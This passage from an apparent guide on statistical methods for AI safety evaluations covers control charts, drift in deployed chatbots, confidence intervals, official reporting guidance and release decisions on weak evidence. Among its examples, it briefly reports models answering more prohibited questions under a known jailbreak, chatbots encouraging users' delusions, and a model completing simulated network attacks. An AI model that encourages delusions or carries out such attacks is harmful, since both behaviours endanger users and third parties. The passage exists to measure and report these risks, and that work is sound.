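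With a fixed list of prompts, the team should also keep a record for each prompt. Two prompts that passed for 30 nights and now fail every night are much clearer evidence of a change than a dip in the overall rate. The CUSUM and g-chart formulas also assume that every trial has the same chance of failure, which isn't true of a fixed list.

### Overdispersion and Laney's chart

Related prompts make the limits on a p-chart too narrow, as they do on a funnel plot. Suppose each night's 20 prompts come from four new templates with five prompts each, and all five prompts from a template always get the same verdict. If the underlying pass rate is 90%, two or more templates will fail on 5.2% of nights, leaving 10 or fewer passes. The p-chart would then give a false alarm about every 19 nights.

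David Laney's p′-chart, published in 2002, adjusts the limits to the variation actually seen from night to night:

1. Convert each baseline night's pass rate to a z-score, its distance from the centre line in standard errors.
2. Take the absolute difference between each night's z-score and the next, and average these differences.
3. Divide the average by 1.128, the value expected if only binomial chance is at work. Call the result σ_z.
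4. Set the limits at p ± 3 × σ_z × standard error.

If σ_z is 1, the limits don't change. If it is 1.5, the lower limit in the 20-trial example falls from 69.9% to 59.8%, so the chart signals only at 11 or fewer passes. A fixed list of prompts usually gives a σ_z below 1, which narrows the limits.

The method uses differences between neighbouring nights, so one lasting drop during the baseline barely affects σ_z, though it would inflate an ordinary standard deviation. Like a widened funnel plot, Laney's chart treats all the variation it measures as normal. The team should therefore first fix any cause it can, such as an unreliable grader, and then adjust the limits for the variation that remains.

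### Changes in deployed models

Commercial models can change a great deal over a few months. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. On 100 sensitive questions that the models were not supposed to answer directly, GPT-4 answered 21 in March and 5 in June, while GPT-3.5 went from 2 to 8. Fisher's exact test, which treats the replies as independent, gives p = 0.001 for GPT-4's change and p = 0.10 for GPT-3.5's, so GPT-3.5's change could be chance. With a well-known jailbreak added to the questions, GPT-4's answer rate fell from 78% in March to 31% in June.

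Chen and colleagues also measured how often the same version of a model gave different answers when run twice. GPT-3.5's answers to 27% of the questions in an opinion survey changed between March and June. Two runs of the same version differed on 2.8% of answers for the March version and 7.0% for the June version, so randomness within a version explains only a small part of the 27%.

A change in format can look like a change in ability. In one of their tests, on 50 programming problems, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran as delivered fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. After the researchers removed everything that wasn't code, 52% of the earlier version's answers passed the tests, compared with 70% of the June version's.

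*ChatLog* (2023) tracked ChatGPT month by month and found that its scores changed in steps. Its score on a reading comprehension test fell from 58% in March to 48% in April, and scores across the study's tests shifted notably again between June and July.

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) tested how chatbots respond to simulated users with delusional or conspiratorial ideas in 20-turn conversations. They compared their October 2025 results with those the SpiralBench project had published in August for the same 14 opening prompts. In August, the model behind the name "gpt-5-chat-latest" showed about ten times as much negative behaviour, such as encouraging delusions, as positive behaviour, such as pushing back. In October, the ratio under the same name was roughly reversed.

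The scores for ChatGPT-4o stayed about the same, so a difference between the two teams' methods is a less likely explanation. But with only two dates, nobody can tell when the newer model changed, or whether it changed once or several times. Kaplan also points out that none of these studies reports the smallest change it could have detected.

Continuous monitoring would show when a change happened, but running a full benchmark every day is expensive. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes Daily-Bench, a project that tracked five commercial models and stopped after 40 days because of the cost.

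In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) present a much cheaper way to detect that a model has changed. They send the model the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply, and record the probabilities the model assigns to the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate slightly between requests, so the method tests whether their averages have shifted. Hourly checks cost about $0.14 a year per model at GPT-4.1 prices, compared with $332 for hourly runs of a 100-question benchmark. In experiments on open models, the method could detect a single step of fine-tuning.

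Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 services from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, using a running average and standard deviation as the baseline. Such a signal shows that something about the service has changed, but not whether the model has become less safe. It could trigger a full safety test. Only 23% of the services they could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned the probabilities the method needs.

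In the position paper *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, which presents no data, Xie (2026) argues that teams should treat monitoring of deployed models in general as a process control problem. They would choose a score, such as how often the model refuses, learn how it normally varies, and set an alarm threshold that keeps false alarms rare. Xie adds that a team may have to replace uncertainty estimates made under the old conditions after an alarm.

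### When a two-version test is better

Control charts are designed to detect changes that could happen at any time. When a developer releases a new version, the date of the possible change is known, so comparing the two versions directly is usually faster. With 20 trials per release and one release a month, a p-chart would take about a year on average to detect a lasting fall in the pass rate from 90% to 80%. The two-version test calculated earlier, with about 220 trials per version, has an 80% chance of detecting the same fall before the new version is released.

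A sequence of releases is also a poor source for a baseline. A team with six releases a year would take more than three years to collect 20 points, and each point would come from a different model. Those points would show how much the pass rate usually differs between releases, which is useful, but not how much it varies for an unchanged model.

The team can still use nightly results to test the effect of a known change. If it updates the system prompt, it can pool the ten nights before and the ten nights after, which gives 200 trials on each side for an ordinary two-version test. It has to take the date of the update from its change log. If it instead picks the point on the chart where the drop looks largest, the test will give far more false alarms than its p-value suggests.

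Comparing each release only with the previous one can miss a gradual decline. Suppose the pass rate falls by 2 points with each of five releases, from 90% to 80%. With 200 trials per release, Fisher's test has less than a 10% chance of detecting the first fall. If the team also compares every release with the original version, it has about a 75% chance of detecting the full 10-point fall by the fifth release.

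## Reporting the result and acting on it

A reader who sees only "75%, down from 90%" can't tell whether the change could be due to chance, because almost every method described so far needs the counts. The table lists the minimum that reader needs, which fits in a short report. It is filled in for the refusal test from the earlier sections.

| What to report | In the refusal test |
|---|---|
| Passes and trials, as counts | Old version 18 of 20, new version 15 of 20 |
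| Distinct prompts and repeats | 40 prompts, 20 for each version, each sent once |
| Interval for each rate, with its method | 70% to 97% and 53% to 89% (95%, Wilson) |
| Difference, with its interval and method | A fall of 15 points; from a fall of 38 to a rise of 9 (95%, Newcombe) |
| Conditions held constant | System prompt, temperature, token limit and grader |
| Other comparisons made | None |
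| Smallest fall the test could reliably detect | 43 points, from 90% to 47% (80% power, Fisher's test) |

The first two rows matter most because readers can calculate the intervals from them. The number of prompts is as important as the number of trials. "80 of 100" could mean 100 prompts sent once each or ten prompts sent ten times each, and the second may give only as much information as about 18 independent trials.

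Testers who report a decline can easily leave out the other comparisons they made. Suppose a team tests 12 categories of harm before and after an update, with 20 trials per category each time, and the model's underlying pass rate stays at 90% in every category. The chance that at least one category falls by three or more passes is about 68%. If the team publishes only that category, readers will see a decline without the other results that would have shown it could easily be chance.

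If a language model did the grading, the report should also give the number of verdicts that people checked and how many they changed.

### The same result in three sentences

A tester who wants to draw attention to the refusal test might write:

> Safety dropped sharply in the new version, from 90.0% to 75.0%, and failures more than doubled.

A tester who wants to release the new version might write:

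> The update had no effect on safety (p = 0.41).

An accurate version is a little longer:

> The new version passed 15 of 20 adversarial prompts and the old version passed 18 of 20, a fall of 15 percentage points (95% interval: from a fall of 38 points to a rise of 9). The test was too small to show whether the underlying pass rate changed.

The first sentence claims that the model became less safe, while the accurate one describes what happened in 40 trials. "Safety" is also too broad a term for one set of refusal prompts. The decimal in "90.0%" suggests a precision that 20 trials can't provide, since each verdict moves the rate by 5 points. With fewer than 100 trials, one verdict moves the rate by more than a point, so whole percentages are enough. A decimal can help readers guess a missing count, but printing the count is better, since 71.4% could be 5 of 7, 15 of 21 or 75 of 105.

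Failures rose from 2 to 5, so they more than doubled, but the usual approximate 95% interval for that ratio runs from about 0.5 to 11. The data are therefore also compatible with failures having nearly halved. If one more of the old version's trials had failed, the increase would have been 67% instead of 150%. The same result is also a 17% relative fall in the pass rate, so a writer can make the change sound large or small by choosing which rate to divide. Reporting the difference in percentage points next to the counts avoids this, because the difference is the same size for passes and failures.

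Reporting "no effect" would be the opposite mistake, since the interval also includes a 30-point fall. "No significant difference" would be technically correct, but many readers would take it to mean "no difference". It is accurate to write that the test was too small.

### Charts that overstate or hide a change

Error bars can represent different quantities. For the new version's 75%, bars of one standard error run from 65% to 85%, while the 95% Wilson interval runs from 53% to 89%. A chart that doesn't identify its error bars can make a result look about twice as precise as it is. For physical measurements, NIST has long required laboratories that report an expanded uncertainty (the half-width of an interval) to state the multiplier used to calculate it. It also asks for a list of the sources of uncertainty, separating those evaluated by statistical methods from the rest. A safety tester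 could similarly give the sampling interval and describe what is known about the grader's errors.

Some bars and bands show the range of the results, from lowest to highest, rather than a confidence interval. In AISI's chart of progress on the 32-step simulated attack, each model has a line for its average number of steps and a shaded band from its lowest run to its highest. A range tends to widen with more runs, because each run is another chance of an extreme result, while a confidence interval for the average narrows. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the range of 10 runs is on average about a third wider than the range of 5, but the confidence interval is about 40% narrower.

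This can make the least certain part of a chart look the most precise. Beyond 10 million tokens, the number of runs for Claude Opus 4.5 drops from 15 to 5. Even if the scores were just as variable, that drop would on average narrow the band by about a third, while the confidence interval around the average would more than double in width. AISI labels the band correctly and marks where the number of runs falls, so a careful reader can allow for it. But a reader who mistakes the band for a confidence interval will think the average is more certain after the drop, when it is less certain.

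A line drawn between two results suggests a trend, although nobody measured anything in between. As calculated earlier, two 20-trial tests of an unchanged model with an underlying rate of 80% differ by at least 10 points more than half the time, so most of these lines would have a visible slope. If the vertical axis runs from 70% to 100%, a fall from 90% to 75% takes up half the height of the chart. A third result helps less than it seems to. If no two of the three results are equal, an unchanged model has a one-in-six chance of producing them in falling order.

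A better display shows two separate points, each with its interval, and prints the difference and its interval beside them. Arawjo uses gradient plots, which replace the bar with shading, and cites research in which readers judged results more accurately from these plots than from bars with error bars. He also criticises ChainForge, an earlier tool of his own, for plotting bars without error bars, "inviting overconfident decisions".

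### What official guidance asks for

The main American guidance is NIST AI 800-2, the draft mentioned earlier, which sets out voluntary practices. NIST took comments on it until the end of March 2026. In July, NAAIMES, an international network of government AI institutes, published *Best Practice* (2026), which still links to that draft.

The last part of the NIST AI 800-2 draft covers reporting. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by a group of researchers at Princeton University, describes the three practices in that part: analyse the results statistically and quantify uncertainty, share the evaluation's details and data, and qualify the claims. The draft suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for each test item as well as totals, and treats releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It also warns that an interval may not account for variation in prompt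 format or task conditions.

NAAIMES gives more advice on running a test than on reporting it. It advises evaluators to use the same scoring criteria and graders in every comparison, to check automated grading against human judgement on a representative sample, and to record each change they make to the protocol and how it affected the results. It does not cover the interpretation of results. It also excludes refusal tests, red-team tests and evaluations of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, so most of the safety tests discussed here fall outside its scope. Studies of uplift, meaning how much an AI system helps a person carry out a task, are excluded too. NIST published a separate draft on them in November, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

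In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's AI Safety Institute proposes that "almost all evaluations should include confidence intervals". It also asks evaluators to report the model version and settings, the grader's instructions, the extent of human checking, and any relationship they have with the developer.

The post's example is a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, with a 95% interval of 74% to 89%. These limits match the Wilson interval, though the post doesn't name a method. The post describes the interval as the range of scores to expect from a repeat with similar questions, which is not quite right because the repeat's score would also vary by chance. About one repeat in six would fall outside an interval of this kind.

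The post then compares 83 with 87 passes out of 100 and concludes from the overlapping intervals that there may be no reason to think the second model is better. That is reasonable because Newcombe's interval for the difference runs from 6 points worse to 14 points better for the second model. But overlap is an unreliable test, as the earlier comparison of 70 with 55 passes showed, so an evaluator who follows the post should add an interval for the difference.

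ISED also discusses what to withhold, such as working jailbreaks and questions about weapons. A tester can withhold these and still follow the list above. An attacker learns nothing useful from the number of prompts, the number of repeats or the width of an interval, so secrecy is a good reason to withhold the prompts but not these figures.

Arawjo objects that this guidance calls for intervals without specifying which method to use for small tests or for scores from an AI grader. This gap is serious because an evaluator told only to add a confidence interval will probably use the Wald formula. NIST argues in its statistical report that no one formula fits every evaluation, so the evaluator has to choose a method that suits the goal and the data. A default method is compatible with both positions. A tester could use the Wilson interval for independent pass/fail trials and explain any departure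 from it.

### Whether every test should repeat its prompts

The Princeton researchers want the final guidance to require several runs of every task, whereas the draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. They run each task five times themselves. They argue that a single run can't distinguish between two models that have the same average but fail in very different ways. One may fail the same tasks every time, so its developer knows what to fix, while the other fails different tasks in each run.

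The researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability improved only slightly while accuracy rose steadily. They ask evaluators to report how much the result on each task varies between runs, and not to present a single run as proof that a system is reliable. They also want reports to state how severe the failures were, because an average counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted database equally.

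These are good reasons to repeat tasks when measuring how consistently an agent behaves. But requiring five runs for every test would have a drawback the comment doesn't discuss. With a fixed total number of runs, it allows only a fifth as many prompts, which usually makes an estimate of a refusal rate less precise. One compromise is to repeat a random subset of the prompts and report the variation between runs separately.

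Another response, The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), asks NIST to consider readers without technical training, because evaluation results increasingly inform certification, regulatory compliance and insurance. An insurer who doesn't know what a Newcombe interval is can still understand "the test was too small to show whether the rate changed".

### One published result against the list

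AISI's April 2026 report on Claude Mythos Preview meets much of this standard. It gives the main result as a count, 3 of 10 attempts, and states the token budget and the number of runs for each model. It also explains how the simulated network differs from a real one, which has active defenders and penalties for setting off alarms.

The report gives no confidence interval for the 3 of 10. The Wilson interval is 11% to 60%, so the model might complete the attack in only one of nine attempts or in more than half. For the hardest standalone hacking tasks, the report gives a success rate of 73% and an average of five runs, but not the number of tasks, so readers can't calculate an interval. It also omits the number of attempts the model made at the industrial simulation, which it failed to complete.

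These omissions matter less for the report's main conclusion than they would for a comparison. AISI concludes that the model is "at least capable" of attacking small, weakly defended systems on its own once it has access to a network. The three completed attacks are good evidence of what the model can do in the simulation, whatever its underlying success rate. A claim that the model completes such attacks 30% of the time, or that a later version had improved, would need the interval.

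### Deciding on weak evidence

A report should describe the evidence, but a release decision also depends on the consequences of each possible mistake. A team can reasonably hold back a model because of a result that it reported as weak evidence. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises French advice to start from the decision, by asking whom the test will inform and which results would change the next step.

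Suppose a team believes, before the refusal test, that an update has a 5% chance of causing a serious decline. A needless delay would cost $100,000, and releasing a model with a serious decline would cost $1 million. All these figures are invented. The team should hold the release if

chance of decline × cost of a missed decline > (1 − chance of decline) × cost of a needless delay

With these costs, releasing and not releasing are equally good choices when the chance of a decline is 1 in 11, or about 9%. Before the test, the chance is 5%, so the team would release.

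Now suppose the old version passes 18 of 20 trials and the new one passes 15. These results are 2.2 times as probable if the underlying rates are the observed 90% and 75% as they are if both versions share the best-fitting single rate, 82.5%. A ratio of 2.2 is weak evidence, but it raises the chance of a decline from 5% to about 10.5%. The expected cost is then about $105,000 for releasing and about $90,000 for holding, so the team should hold the release, even though the p-value is 0.41 and the model is probably unchanged.

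The answer depends on how much worse a missed decline would be than a delay. If it were only twice as bad, the team would need a 33% chance of decline before holding, so it should release. If it were 100 times as bad, the threshold would be about 1%. The team then shouldn't release based on a 20-trial test, because even the original 5% chance of decline is above that threshold.

The developer bears the losses from a delay, but other people may suffer much of the harm from a missed decline, so the developer can give a missed decline less weight relative to a delay than a regulator or a user would. This is a good reason to describe the result separately from the decision. If the report says "we found no decline" because the team decided to release, an outsider who weighs the harms differently can't reconsider the decision. The team could instead write: "This is weak evidence of a decline. We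 are holding the release while we run more trials."

### The risk of reacting to every dip

The opposite danger is that the team keeps responding to noise, as Western Electric did when it adjusted machines that were working properly. The statistician W. Edwards Deming called this tampering. In *Out of the Crisis* (1986), he describes an experiment in which someone drops marbles through a funnel at a target, and they land around it at random. If the person responds to each miss by moving the funnel the same distance in the opposite direction, the variance of the landing points doubles. This happens because each marble's miss combines its own random error with the previous marble's, which the adjustment carried over.

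An AI team can do the same. Suppose it wants a model to refuse about 70% of a set of borderline requests, and after each 20-trial test it retunes the model by the full gap between the result and 70%. Chance alone gives those results a standard error of about 10 points. The underlying rate would have stayed at 70% if the team had left the model alone, but retuning makes it vary by about 10 points from one update to the next. Users might get a model that refuses 60% of these requests one month and 80% the next.

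Deming's argument applies more to changing the model than to delaying its release. The team loses a day if it holds the release for a day, but the delay doesn't make the model less stable. Rewriting the system prompt in response to one low score might make it less stable, and the team would also have to test the new prompt. A team can therefore justify a pause on much weaker evidence than it would need for a fix.

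The best use of the pause is to run more trials immediately. The team should set the number beforehand and, as with any retest, use new prompts and exclude the first results. The table compares four rules a team might apply to every update after testing each version with 20 trials.

| Rule for holding a release | Unchanged model held | Fall from 90% to 75% caught |
|---|---|---|
| Significant decline by Fisher's two-sided test | 0.6% | 14% |
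| At least 3 fewer passes | 9% | 58% |
| At least 2 fewer passes | 21% | 74% |
| At least 2 fewer passes, then a fall of at least 7 points in 200 new trials per version | 0.3% | 73% |

*Independent trials; the unchanged model has an underlying pass rate of 90%. The last row uses a normal approximation for the 200 new trials.*

A team that waits for statistical significance in the first 20 trials will miss a 15-point fall about six times out of seven. If it holds every release that has at least two fewer passes, it catches about three in four such falls but also holds a fifth of its unchanged models. With the follow-up, it catches nearly as many falls and holds almost no unchanged models, apart from the short pause while the new trials run. An unchanged model goes to a follow-up in 21% of updates, which adds an average of about 83 trials per update.

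The two-stage rule still misses about a quarter of 15-point falls, nearly all of them in the first 20 trials, and it would miss most 5-point falls. If the team can run 200 trials per version for every update, it should do so from the start. The same 7-point threshold would then catch about 99% of the 15-point falls and hold about 1% of unchanged models.
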